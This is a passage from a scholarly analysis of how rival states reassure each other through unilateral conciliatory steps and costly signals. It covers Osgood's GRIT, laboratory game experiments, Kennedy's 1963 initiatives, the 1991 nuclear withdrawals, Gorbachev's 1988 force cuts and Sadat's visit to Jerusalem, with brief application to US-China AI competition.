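d*O*/d*t* = *rP* − *uO* + *h*

Here *r* is how strongly each side matches the other's behaviour, *u* is how strongly it restrains itself, and *h* is its hostility. If *u* is greater than *r*, both sides settle at a coerciveness of *h*/(*u* − *r*). With the chapter's values of 0.3 for *r*, 0.8 for *u* and 5 for *h*, that level is 10.

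Suppose one side cuts its coerciveness from 10 to 5 as a single gesture but remains as hostile as before. Both sides then drift back to 10. If it gives up its hostility for good, so that its *h* falls to zero, it settles at about 2.7 and its rival at about 7.3. The rival becomes less coercive because it has less to match, though it is as hostile as before. This supports Osgood's insistence on a lasting change of policy, but it also shows the danger, because the conciliatory side is now far less coercive than its rival. Both reach zero only if the rival's hostility disappears too, and the equations don't explain why it would, which Osgood's psychology was meant to do.

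Bartos and Wehr also simulated an opponent that escalates no matter what the other side does, by giving one side a *u* of −1. Its coerciveness then rises without limit, and so does the other side's, even though the other side would have preferred to calm things down. Such an opponent resembles a greedy state, and no amount of restraint by the peaceful side would stop it.

In ordinary bargaining, neither side gives anything up until both have agreed on what each will give. The Clinton St. Quarterly describes the result as a waiting game in which each side does nothing while trying to force concessions from the other. A state using GRIT moves first and accepts a different kind of step in reply, so the two sides do not have to agree on which steps are equivalent. Osgood called the process "more like courtship than marriage" and thought it could give formal negotiations the momentum they often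 lack. The drawback is that the rival has not signed anything or agreed to any inspection.

A large costly signal is convincing if a greedy state would refuse to send it. A typical GRIT step sacrifices so little that a greedy state could copy it, and it is uncertain whether such small steps carry enough information. Bidgood cites an objection by Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of trust between states, that the temptation to cheat grows each round as the stakes rise. GRIT does not ensure that a state that behaved well over small matters will do so over large ones. Osgood's rules limit how much the first state can lose in any one round, but a patient greedy state could follow them until a step was large enough to be worth exploiting.

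Horowitz had a more basic doubt. He saw the Cold War as a conflict of national interests, which goodwill could not resolve, and he found little proof that a highly rational policy could succeed among officials who behave irrationally under stress. Osgood's own account of stress makes this last objection harder to answer, because the government that starts GRIT is likely to be as anxious as its rival. Horowitz also expected resistance from arms workers, whose jobs depended on the Cold War. Psychologists have tested parts of the scheme in laboratory games, but its supporters have relied mainly on two episodes from the Cold War.

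### The Kennedy experiment of 1963

Osgood thought that most real examples of GRIT were isolated acts, such as the step-by-step withdrawal of American and Soviet tanks that had faced each other in Berlin in the early 1960s. His one exception was the period from June to November 1963, which the sociologist Amitai Etzioni called the Kennedy experiment.

President Kennedy gave a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. He praised the Russians for their achievements and said that both sides would have to change. He also announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes him as saying, "We will not be the first to resume." The pledge did not cover underground tests.

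The Soviet government stopped jamming Voice of America broadcasts so that its citizens could hear the speech, and printed the full text in its two main newspapers. On 15 June the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, welcomed Kennedy's initiative and announced that he had ordered a halt to strategic bomber production. The Soviet Union also paused its nuclear tests, although Bunn notes that it made no formal announcement. Within ten days of the speech the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and on 25 July their negotiators initialled a treaty banning all but underground tests.

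Over the following months, each side announced cuts in its production of fissile material (the uranium and plutonium used in warheads), lower military spending and modest troop withdrawals from the front lines in Central Europe. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example". According to Bunn, the two governments consulted informally before each announcement but did not negotiate the details, and nobody verified the cuts. The announcements are therefore better evidence of what the leaders wanted each other to believe than of what they did.

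The exchange slowed in the autumn, and Etzioni thought its success was partly to blame. The Soviet Union had begun to offer its own initiatives, and Washington had to match them or see the new mood weaken. The administration worried that public hopes were too high, West Germany objected, and an election year was approaching. Bunn replied in his 2013 article that Etzioni had missed further initiatives under Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson.

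Kennedy was probably not following Osgood's plan. Bunn wrote in 2013 that the president knew Osgood's book. Bidgood found a copy listed in Kennedy's papers, but a man in Ann Arbor, Michigan, had sent it in, so the listing does not show that Kennedy read it. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had heard of GRIT only recently and that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. Kennedy's opening move closely matched Osgood's rules, with a declared change of attitude and a small, visible step, but he had not prepared the long series of further steps that Osgood's plan relied on.

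The missile crisis may also explain the thaw. An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that the test ban might never have happened without the shock of the crisis and Khrushchev's political desperation. He needed relief from the cost of the arms race and a higher standard of living at home. On this view, both governments already wanted to reduce tension, so Kennedy's gesture did not have to change anyone's mind.

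Negotiations were also under way before the speech. Kennedy announced in it that high-level talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow, so the two governments had already arranged them. His staff had sounded out the Soviet side informally about what he would say. The hotline agreement came only ten days after the speech, so officials had probably done much of that work beforehand too.

The test ban and the hotline are therefore weak evidence for GRIT. The later cutbacks are somewhat better evidence, because no treaty required them. But the two governments had consulted first and announced their cuts in fissile material production in parallel, so neither was simply responding to a unilateral step by the other. The cutbacks were also modest, and the Clinton St. Quarterly observes that neither side closed off any future options. A greedy state could have made most of the same announcements.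 Most likely, the crisis made both leaders willing to reduce tension, and the speech gave them a way to begin. Osgood had hoped for more, since he meant GRIT to work on a rival that still expected the worst.

### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced much larger steps in a televised speech. He promised to bring home all US ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons deployed overseas and to destroy them, along with the rest of the US stock of such weapons. He also promised that in "normal circumstances" the United States would stop deploying tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use in battle, on surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* interprets this phrase as reserving a right to redeploy them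 in a crisis. Bush also took strategic bombers off alert. A small tactical nuclear force stayed in Europe.

Gorbachev replied on 5 October. Among other measures, he promised to eliminate all Soviet nuclear artillery shells and the nuclear warheads of tactical missiles. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, president of the newly independent Russia, reaffirmed these promises and expanded them somewhat. Bunn calls the resulting nuclear arms reductions the fastest ever.

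The two governments could move this quickly because they did without a treaty. Corin explains in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that their promises were politically but not legally binding, and that neither side could verify the other's compliance. In *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, Sokov and Potter (2018) recommend the episode as a model for times when formal negotiations would meet strong resistance, because a president can take such measures without the legislature's approval. A later president could also abandon them without that approval.

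Bunn and Bidgood treat the withdrawals as an application of GRIT. Bush did act first, publicly and without a treaty, and he kept a nuclear deterrent. But he broke Osgood's rule against a large and sudden opening. His staff put the package together in about three weeks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed*. He did not start small and wait to see whether the Soviet Union would respond before risking more, so his announcement was closer to a single large signal than to Osgood's gradual exchange.

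Bush was also motivated more by the weakness of the Soviet state than by a wish to reassure it. In August 1991 a failed coup in Moscow had raised fears that the central government might lose control of its nuclear weapons, and Bush thought a treaty would take too long to negotiate. He wanted American withdrawals to prompt Gorbachev to match them. Gorbachev probably needed little persuading. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2016) show that Bush's initiatives took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. As the Soviet Union broke up, Moscow also had reason to gather in scattered warheads, whatever it thought of American intentions.

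The withdrawals are good evidence that two governments that already want similar cuts can make them faster through matching announcements than through a treaty. They are much weaker evidence on whether such announcements can win over a hostile rival, because the Soviet leadership was no longer hostile by the autumn of 1991.

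## Do reassuring steps work in experiments?

In laboratory games, people usually become more cooperative when the other player takes conciliatory steps, but they remain much warier than Kydd's model predicts. Surveys suggest that costly signals are least persuasive to the people who most distrust the rival.

Experiments can isolate the effect of conciliation in a way the Cold War cases cannot, because researchers can give similar people different opponents, some conciliatory and some not, and compare how they behave.

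### GRIT in the laboratory

The experiments on GRIT use versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The greedy player in Kydd's game has these preferences. Over many rounds, even such a player can gain by cooperating, as long as this keeps the other side cooperating.

Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds each. The supposed human opponent actually followed one of four programmed strategies. Under the GRIT strategy, it made a general statement of intent, announced its choices, and retaliated to some extent when exploited. Another strategy used announcements to deceive, and another played tit-for-tat without messages. GRIT was better at winning cooperation, but its advantage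 faded near the end of the game. Players who sensed that the game was nearly over had less future cooperation to lose by defecting. A state might reason the same way if it thought one more advance in AI would decide the contest for good.

Osgood wanted a government to invite reciprocation without demanding it. Lindskold and Finch (1981) tested something close to this rule in *Styles of Announcing Conciliation*. Their 48 subjects, half of them women, also played 30 rounds against a simulated player. After the tenth round, some subjects received a handwritten note saying, in effect, that the other player would cooperate if they did. Others received a note saying that the other player would cooperate, because this was how both could earn the most points. A third group received no note. Both notes increased cooperation, but the second, which set no condition, increased it more. The difference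 was clearest in the last ten rounds, when the simulated player always cooperated and was therefore easiest to exploit.

The result favours Osgood's approach over an offer such as "we will slow down if you do". But the unconditional note also gave a reason for cooperating, which may explain part of its effect. The groups were also small, with 16 people in each if the subjects were evenly divided.

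A player in a game with two choices can't take graduated steps, because the only options are to cooperate or defect completely. Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues pointed out this limit in *War Hawks and Peace Doves* and gave 128 male students a game with 21 choices, which researchers could adapt to represent an arms race. Marc Pilisuk, who had also published a test of Osgood's proposal with Paul Skolnick in 1968, later made the game resemble an arms race more closely.

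*Experimenting with the Arms Race* (Pilisuk, 1984) describes a later version of the game, in which a player could ask to inspect the other's weapons before making the move that decided the payoffs. The other player could refuse, and either could launch a surprise attack. Some players used the inspections to deceive, and some attacked first out of fear even when they had almost no chance of succeeding. Pilisuk then replaced one player with a confederate who followed either tit-for-tat or a conciliatory strategy. Both strategies moved the real players markedly towards disarmament.

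Tit-for-tat also worked, so generosity alone probably does not explain the results. The players may have responded to any opponent whose behaviour was consistent and easy to understand. In *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, Patchen (1987) reviewed experiments, computer simulations and studies of relations between states. The laboratory and international studies agreed that a state generally does well to reciprocate its rival's actions, and to take unilateral cooperative steps when the two are stuck in mutual competition. This is more cautious than Osgood's rule of continuing to take such steps even when the rival does not respond. Svenn Lindskold's own 1978 review of the laboratory research was more favourable to GRIT and found strong support for its individual steps.

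These experiments show how people respond to GRIT, but not whether a frightened government would dare to begin it. The simulated player, which had nothing to lose, cooperated in all of the last ten rounds, both in Lindskold and Finch's experiment and in another with 96 subjects described in *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold, 1979). A real state that was losing ground might well have stopped cooperating.

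### A test of Kydd's game

In Yoder and Haynes's experiment, people played both sides of Kydd's two-round game. The 321 subjects, almost all undergraduates at Purdue University, played it between 24 and 43 times in a session, with a randomly chosen partner each time. Before each game, the players learned their own type and the chance that their partner was security-seeking. This chance, which is Kydd's initial level of trust, *t*, was one third, one half or two thirds.

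The payoffs were ranked as in Kydd's game. In the second round, a player earned $1 for their favorite outcome, $0.67 for their second favorite, $0.33 if both players defected, and nothing if their partner exploited them. The first-round multiplier, α, ranged from 0.2 to 2. Between the rounds, players guessed their partner's type, earning 50 cents if they were right, and stated how sure they were.

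The results moved in the direction Kydd's theory predicts. Both types cooperated less as the first-round stakes (α) rose, but greedy players' cooperation fell sharply between α = 0.2 and α = 0.4, while security-seeking players' cooperation held roughly steady up to 0.6. A cooperative first move was therefore better evidence of good intentions when more was at stake. Security-seeking players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest.

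If half of all players were security-seeking, a greedy player was more than two-thirds as likely as a security-seeking one to cooperate at the lowest stakes, but only about one-fifth as likely at the highest. A cooperative move would persuade the receiver in the earlier example, who began with a *p* of 0.4 and needed 0.6, only if a greedy player was at most four-ninths as likely as a security-seeking one to make it. Cooperation would therefore have persuaded that receiver at the highest stakes but not at the lowest.

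Subjects' trust rose more after a partner cooperated at high stakes than at low ones. But few security-seeking players cooperated when the stakes were highest. Pairs of security-seeking players therefore cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes had been intermediate, as Kydd's theory predicts.

Pairs of security-seeking players cooperated less often than the model predicts. Yoder and Haynes tested 18 combinations of trust and stakes, and in 14 of them the model predicts that every such pair will cooperate in the second round. With all levels of trust combined, the share of pairs that did so peaked at just over 40 per cent. It reached 54 per cent under the best conditions, when each player had a two-thirds chance of facing a security-seeking partner. When the chance was one third, 60 to 80 per cent of these pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes.

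Part of the problem was excessive caution. Security-seeking players defected in the first round 43.4 per cent of the time even when cooperating had the higher expected payoff, given how the other subjects actually played. With high trust and an α of 0.6, a player who cooperated in the first round could expect to earn $0.91 over the game, against $0.65 for one who defected.

The players' stated beliefs help to explain why. Yoder and Haynes compared security-seeking players who cooperated in the first round, as they should have, with those who defected. After seeing a partner cooperate, the cooperators raised their trust by 25 percentage points on average and the defectors by 19. The cooperators guessed their partner's type correctly 79 per cent of the time, and the defectors 65 per cent. Yoder and Haynes conclude that some people, though not all, assume the worst in the way offensive realists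 describe. Dislike of risk may also have contributed. Because the players stated their beliefs after their own first move, some defectors may have been justifying what they had just done.

These rates were low even though the game favoured cooperation. Preliminary trials used only the one-third chance, and reassurance succeeded so rarely that Yoder and Haynes added the higher levels of trust. They tested no level below one third, where the range of workable stakes is even narrower. If American and Chinese officials trust each other less than that, the experiment probably overstates how easily they could reassure each other with a single step.

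### Who believes a costly signal?

Players in this game could not dispute what a partner had done or given up, but governments argue about both. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) used two survey experiments to study how members of the American public interpreted signals from Iran around the 2015 agreement that limited its nuclear programme. People who least needed reassurance were the most likely to change their minds. Those with a generally suspicious outlook tended to dismiss signals that conflicted with it. As a result, the signals widened the disagreement among Americans.

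An example shows how this differs from the reasoning in Kydd's model. Suppose one observer puts the chance that a rival is security-seeking at 60 per cent and another puts it at 20. The rival then takes a step that a greedy state would be half as likely to take as a security-seeking one. By Bayes' rule, the first observer should move to 75 per cent and the second to 33. If the second dismisses the step as a trick and stays at 20, the gap between them grows from 40 points to 55. A government containing both would be more divided, and its policy would depend on which of them was in charge.

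Experience in office does not seem to remove these differences. Keren Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran an experiment on members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both sunk costs and tied hands affected how resolved the members thought another state was. But members differed greatly in how credible they found the signals, and these differences followed their foreign policy views rather than their military or political experience. The experiment was about resolve, so it is only indirect evidence on reassurance.

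Leaders also discuss such signals with advisers, but the evidence so far suggests that group discussion does not correct individual bias. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Carly Wayne, Kertzer and two colleagues found that groups initially rated an adversary's resolve higher than individuals did, and then revised that estimate less when they received new information. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022) reported three experiments in which groups were just as prone as individuals to reactive devaluation, the habit of thinking less of an offer because an adversary made it. If first impressions are this durable, a single reassuring step is unlikely to change them. Osgood's long series of steps might work better, but these experiments did not test one.

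The closest evidence on the United States and China comes from *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), in which Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran matching survey experiments on the public in both countries. They found signs of security-dilemma thinking in each, especially among the Chinese respondents. Asking people to consider the other side's point of view changed which policies they preferred, but often towards escalation. Someone who imagines how a rival sees the world may conclude that the rival is frightened, or that it is about to attack.

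Haste may make matters worse. *Shooting from the Hip*, by Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer, combines an experiment that put people under time pressure with a survey, an analysis of texts by American Cold War officials and a case study of Reagan. It finds that intuition favours retaliation, while careful thought tends towards diplomacy. This fits Osgood's account of stress and partly supports his rule of announcing each step in advance.

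### From students to governments

Results from undergraduates playing for a dollar may apply to presidents better than one would expect. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, Kertzer (2022) compared 162 pairs of results from experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. Yoder and Haynes add that if officials are more rational than students, they should follow Kydd's model more closely, so the predicted effects of raising or lowering the stakes should hold for them too. By the same argument, officials might cooperate more than the students did. But Yoder and Haynes also cite an experiment in which military officers and students differed significantly in their choices and in how they dealt with uncertainty, although it used realistic scenarios instead of an abstract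 game.

The setting makes it harder to apply these results to AI rivals than the choice of subjects does. In the laboratory, players knew the exact odds that their partner was greedy and saw the partner's move without error. Officials would have to estimate the odds and might be unsure whether a rival had slowed its AI development. Real events also involve much more detail. In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (2023), Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues repeated several survey experiments with more or less context and found that added detail weakened the effects. Officials could overlook a signal that would stand out in a short game if it came amid sanctions, speeches and product launches.

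None of these experiments involved AI or could reproduce what a government might fear losing. A security-seeking player who cooperated in the second round while their partner defected earned 33 cents less than if they had defected too. Many of the students refused even that risk when cooperating was the better bet. A government that feared a rival's decisive strategic advantage would have far more reason to refuse, and the games don't show how much evidence would change its mind.

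## Did the Soviet force cuts of 1988 convince the West?

The Soviet force cuts of 1988 convinced American officials that Mikhail Gorbachev was making a real concession, but many still doubted that Soviet aims had changed. President George H. W. Bush and his advisers remained cautious for another year, until Communist governments were falling in Eastern Europe and Soviet troops had stayed in their barracks. Theorists of costly signals often treat the cuts as a turning point. Researchers can now use declassified documents from both sides to check who believed what and when.

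### What Gorbachev promised

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years, whatever NATO did. In his *Speech to the United Nations, 1988*, he also promised to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and to disband them by 1991. Units trained for assault landings and river crossings would leave too.

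Later accounts sometimes confuse the figures, because the promises covered overlapping areas. The National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (1989), a memorandum agreed between the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, separates them:

| | Cut in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary | Cut in all Soviet forces west of the Urals, including those three countries | Share of Soviet forces west of the Urals |
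|---|---|---|---|
| Troops | 50,000 | 240,000 | 10% |
| Tanks | 5,000 | 10,000 | 23% |
| Artillery pieces | No figure given | 8,500 | 16% |
| Combat aircraft | No figure given | 800 | 7% |

Only about half of the 10,000 tanks were to come from Eastern Europe, though that number rose to 5,300 when Moscow later included its forces in Poland in the cuts. The other 260,000 troops were to come from the eastern and southern Soviet Union. About 60,000 of these were probably soldiers returning from Afghanistan, so their departure was not a new sacrifice.

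### Why the tanks mattered more than the total

A surprise attack on West Germany would have relied on tank divisions already close to the border, and on units that could get them across rivers before NATO mobilised. An army that meant only to defend Eastern Europe would have had much less use for river-crossing units so far forward. *Of MiGs and Plowshares*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that in August 1988 the US Secretary of Defense, Frank Carlucci, named tanks and forward-based bridging equipment among the items that did not fit a defensive doctrine. Gorbachev later offered to withdraw some of the tanks and some of the bridging equipment.

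The cuts fell heavily on tank forces. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*, published in January 1989, the six divisions made up more than 40 per cent of Soviet tank divisions in the forward area, while the 50,000 troops were a tenth of the soldiers there. This is close to the signal Jervis and Glaser had in mind, in which a state gives up forces it would need to attack but keeps most of those it needs for defence.

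A larger troop cut is not necessarily more reassuring. In January 1960 Nikita Khrushchev announced a unilateral reduction of 1.2 million troops, more than twice Gorbachev's figure. Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, found that President Eisenhower's officials accepted the cut as genuine but did not think better of Soviet intentions. They saw that Khrushchev was relying on nuclear missiles instead. Evangelista, in *Explaining the Cold War's end*, adds that Khrushchev combined his reductions with nuclear bluster over Berlin, whereas Gorbachev wanted to reduce the nuclear danger as well. Gorbachev chose to withdraw tanks partly because NATO might have answered a fast armoured attack with nuclear weapons.

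Sceptics asked what would happen to the tanks. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* conceded that the cuts could significantly reduce Moscow's ability to attack by surprise. But it noted that the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact would still have twice as many tanks as NATO and two and a half times as much artillery.

By September 1989 the US National Intelligence Council estimated that up to 2,800 tanks had left Eastern Europe, about half the number promised, along with the main elements of three tank divisions. Gorbachev and his generals had said in January that the Soviet army would destroy or convert these tanks, but it was using them to replace older tanks inside the Soviet Union. It had also kept most of the departing divisions' artillery in Eastern Europe, and was enlarging artillery battalions there from 18 guns to 24.

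The Council still expected "a very significant reduction in the offensive combat power" of Soviet forces in Eastern Europe. According to a separate intelligence estimate that month, quoted by Bowen, the Warsaw Pact could still attack but would need longer to prepare. NATO mainly feared a sudden attack, so the extra warning was valuable even if the tanks were not destroyed.

### Who changed their minds, and when

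The cuts surprised American intelligence, which had expected Moscow to prefer negotiating mutual reductions, though it thought the Soviets might withdraw some troops from Hungary for political effect, according to a November 1988 estimate published in *Reagan, Gorbachev and Bush at Governor's Island* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2008). On the day of the speech, the CIA's chief Soviet analyst, Doug MacEachin, was testifying to a Senate committee when news of the cuts arrived. He admitted that if his office had predicted a week earlier that Moscow would unilaterally cut 500,000 troops, "we would have been told we were crazy."

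Ronald Reagan, then in his last weeks as president, needed little convincing. His view of Gorbachev had begun to change in 1987, after several meetings, and in Moscow in May 1988 he said that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another era. When he and President-elect Bush met Gorbachev in New York just after the speech, Reagan said that it "all sounded good to him". According to Evangelista, both Reagan and George Shultz, his Secretary of State, thought the Cold War was already over when they stepped down in January 1989. The cuts can at most have confirmed this belief.

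Bush told Gorbachev at the same meeting that he needed time to review the issues. His administration then spent months reviewing its whole Soviet policy. In May 1989 he said in a speech in Texas that a new relationship had to be earned, because "promises are never enough". In September he signed a directive that called for changes in the Soviet armed forces that Moscow could reverse only at great cost. By then the withdrawal from Eastern Europe was about half complete.

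Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, was even more suspicious. In his memoirs he called the speech "a largely rhetorical flourish" and recalled fearing that Gorbachev would use the goodwill it created to weaken Western resolve. His deputy, Robert Gates, had argued while at the CIA that Moscow wanted a breathing space to modernise its economy and then its army. In the April 1989 intelligence estimate, some analysts saw the new Soviet policies as largely tactical, while others thought they reflected a fundamental rethinking of Soviet interests.

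European publics seem to have responded sooner, which alarmed their governments. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show senior Italian officials complaining to an American envoy, Paul Nitze, that they would struggle to maintain defence spending as the public's sense of a Soviet threat faded. Two days after the speech, the Los Angeles Times (1988) expected the announcement to affect Western defence budgets well before any Soviet soldier went home. This is evidence of what officials feared, not a measure of public opinion. But it helps explain Scowcroft's hostility, since an announcement that made voters in NATO countries feel safer would have suited a greedy Soviet Union as well as a security-seeking one.

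Bowen distinguishes between believing a signal and changing one's view of the sender. He argues that Bush and Scowcroft accepted the cuts as sincere because Gorbachev was visibly taking a political risk by defying his own army, but that the same risk made them doubt he would last. A step that is politically risky at home can therefore be strong evidence about a leader while remaining weak evidence about the state. For example, if Bush and Scowcroft had been 90 per cent sure that Gorbachev himself was security-seeking, but had put the chance of hardliners replacing him at 40 per cent, the chance of facing a security-seeking Soviet Union in the longer run would have been 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 per cent.

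### One signal among several

The force cuts fit well with Kydd's reading of Gorbachev's policies as reassurance through costly signals. A Soviet Union that still hoped to threaten Western Europe would have lost one of its best means of doing so, while one that wanted only safety could still rely on its nuclear weapons and large remaining army.

The 1988 cuts came in the middle of a series of Soviet steps. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Critics objected that it removed missiles that helped to deter the larger Soviet army while leaving that army in place, and the 1988 cuts partly answered them. Soviet troops were also leaving Afghanistan and were due out by 15 February 1989. In his speech at the United Nations, Gorbachev declared that every country had "freedom of choice",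 and during 1989 he did not send troops to stop Eastern European countries from abandoning Communism.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how such a series could persuade a sceptic. Suppose an official in Washington began with a 10 per cent belief that the Soviet Union was security-seeking, and thought a greedy state half as likely as a security-seeking one to take each of three steps: signing the INF Treaty, leaving Afghanistan and making the force cuts. If these judgements are independent, the official's belief rises to 18 per cent, then 31, then 47. Suppose the official also thought a greedy state only a tenth as likely to give up Eastern Europe. Belief then rises to 90 per cent. The official would remember Eastern Europe as what convinced them, but without the three earlier steps it would have raised their belief only to 53 per cent.

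### Did economic weakness force the cuts?

One rival account holds that Gorbachev had little choice. The Soviet economy was in trouble. In November 1988 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that the country was spending more than twice as much as the United States on its military. The National Intelligence Council called his economic agenda "an overriding consideration". If a greedy state would also have needed the savings, the cuts were weaker evidence of good intentions.

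Evangelista accepts that the economy mattered but argues that it explains too little. Soviet leaders had worried about the economy for decades without making such cuts. If the aim had been to rest and rearm, some generals should have asked for retrenchment, but he found no good evidence that any did. The idea of unilateral cuts came from the Foreign Ministry and civilian researchers, who favoured removing about a million troops. The General Staff studied cuts of 300,000 to 700,000, but only as part of a negotiated deal with NATO.

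Economic need also fails to explain why Gorbachev cut his forces without requiring NATO to cut its own. The American analysts who expected him to seek a trade had sound reasons, since a trade would have saved money and weakened NATO too. He may have been in too much of a hurry to wait years for a treaty, but he could still have made his first cuts far from the front. His advisers had a political purpose in mind. In June 1988 one of them, Georgy Arbatov, suggested that a unilateral cut in tanks would impress European opinion and speed up talks with the next American president. Economic pressure probably explains why Gorbachev wanted a smaller army, and his wish to reassure the West explains much of how he reduced it.

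### Was it the loss of Eastern Europe that convinced Washington?

The political scientist William Wohlforth, quoted by Evangelista, dates the end of the Cold War to 1990, when Moscow made a believable commitment to withdraw its army from Central Europe. In his view, troop cuts could not end the Cold War while the Red Army still held half of Europe.

In Bush's case, the timing supports Wohlforth. Bush began to trust Soviet intentions when he met Gorbachev at Malta in early December 1989, more than three weeks after the Berlin Wall fell. Gorbachev told him there that "we don't consider you an enemy anymore". According to History News Network's *Previously Secret Documents from Soviet and U.S. Files on the 1989 Meeting* (2009), Bush realised during these talks that Gorbachev was offering an arms race in reverse. Some of his officials did not trust Soviet intentions until Germany reunified or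 Moscow cooperated against Iraq. The Malta meeting came so soon after the Wall fell that it is hard to say how much the conversation itself contributed to Bush's change of mind.

Wohlforth's account explains Reagan and Shultz less well, because they were convinced while the Soviet Union still controlled Eastern Europe. It also separates the cuts too sharply from the loss of Eastern Europe. By announcing freedom of choice and troop withdrawals together, Gorbachev implied that Eastern Europeans could change their governments without fear of invasion, so the cuts helped to bring about the events that finally persuaded Bush. Weakness alone did not force Gorbachev to accept those events, since an American official noted that the 380,000 Soviet troops in East Germany were enough to obstruct reunification.

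Savranskaya and Blanton argue that Washington's caution wasted at least a year in which the two sides could have made deep cuts in nuclear weapons. They add that Soviet records prove the more hopeful American analysts right. Bush's team did not have those records, so it was reasonable to wait and see whether the tanks left. But when the tanks did leave, it made little difference, which is harder to defend.

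### What the cuts cost Gorbachev

Gorbachev knew that his generals would object, so he told them as little as he could. He first raised unilateral cuts with the full Politburo on 3 November 1988. The defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, was present, and Gorbachev gave no numbers. Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev thought he looked nervous. Chernyaev advised him to involve the army in the plan and to find housing for the officers who would lose their posts, but Gorbachev never fully did so.

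The army accepted the decision but then resisted it in the details. At a Politburo meeting three weeks after the speech, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze accused the defence ministry of weakening Gorbachev's promise. Gorbachev had pledged to give the remaining forces an exclusively defensive structure, but the ministry now spoke only of a larger defensive "orientation".

The resistance grew as East and West negotiated the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and other weapons. Before the two sides signed it in November 1990, the Soviet military moved huge stocks of equipment east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. It also transferred three army divisions to the navy and claimed they were exempt. Evangelista thinks it almost certain that the civilian leaders did not know. Shevardnadze said the transfer of equipment embarrassed him before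 his Western counterparts, and he soon resigned. The episode was confusing for a rival trying to judge Soviet intentions, because the government and its army were sending different signals.

Bush and Scowcroft were right to think that Gorbachev's own side might try to remove him. In August 1991 Yazov and the head of the KGB joined an attempt to overthrow him. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a former chief of the General Staff who had opposed much of Gorbachev's disarmament, took part and killed himself when the coup failed. The plotters had many grievances besides the force cuts, including the break-up of the Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe.

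## Why did Sadat's 1977 visit to Jerusalem change Israeli minds?

Anwar Sadat, the president of Egypt, flew to Jerusalem while his country was formally at war with Israel and told the Israeli parliament that Egypt accepted Israel as a neighbour. His visit changed Israeli minds because an Arab leader who still hoped to destroy Israel would have avoided such a public step. Unlike Gorbachev, he gave up no weapons. Israelis became far more hopeful about peace, although much of that hope disappeared within two months and most of them still refused to return all the land Egypt wanted back.

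### An offer that sounded like rhetoric

Egypt and Israel had fought four wars in thirty years. In 1967 Israel captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt, along with the Golan Heights, the West Bank and Gaza. Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack in October 1973 to win back land. By the autumn of 1977 the United States was trying to bring all sides to a peace conference in Geneva, but they were arguing about procedure.

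In his *Speech to the Egyptian Parliament* on 9 November, Sadat (1977) said he would accept any procedure at Geneva, because nobody there could stop him demanding the occupied land and a Palestinian state. He added that he was ready to go "to their house, to the Knesset itself", Israel's parliament. Israeli officials joked about the remark, according to Shoufani (1978), in *The Reaction in Israel to the Sadat Initiative*. The newspaper Haaretz warned that Sadat might be trying to turn American opinion against Israel. If Israel had refused the offer, Sadat would have lost little and Israel would have looked like the obstacle to peace.

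Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, sent a formal invitation on 15 November. Sadat landed on the 19th, addressed the Knesset the next day and went home on the 21st.

Sadat's acceptance of Israel was new, though he did not soften his demands. The New York Times' *Transcripts of Anwar el-Sadat and Menahem Begin Addresses to the Israeli Parliament* (1977) show him insisting on complete withdrawal from the land occupied in 1967, including Arab Jerusalem, and on a Palestinian state. He also said he had not come to make a separate peace for Egypt. But he admitted that Arab states had rejected Israel and that their representatives would not even exchange greetings with Israelis. He then told his audience that "we welcome you among us with full security and safety", and offered Israel any international guarantees it wanted.

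Most Israelis thought Sadat's speech was hardline. One Knesset member, Moshe Shamir, complained to Haaretz that it "was not like his action". But Sadat expected the visit itself to matter. He called the suspicion between the two sides a psychological barrier that made up 70 per cent of the problem. Berenji (2020), in *Sadat and the Road to Jerusalem*, argues that Sadat hoped to make Israel feel secure enough to trade land for peace.

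### What the visit cost Sadat

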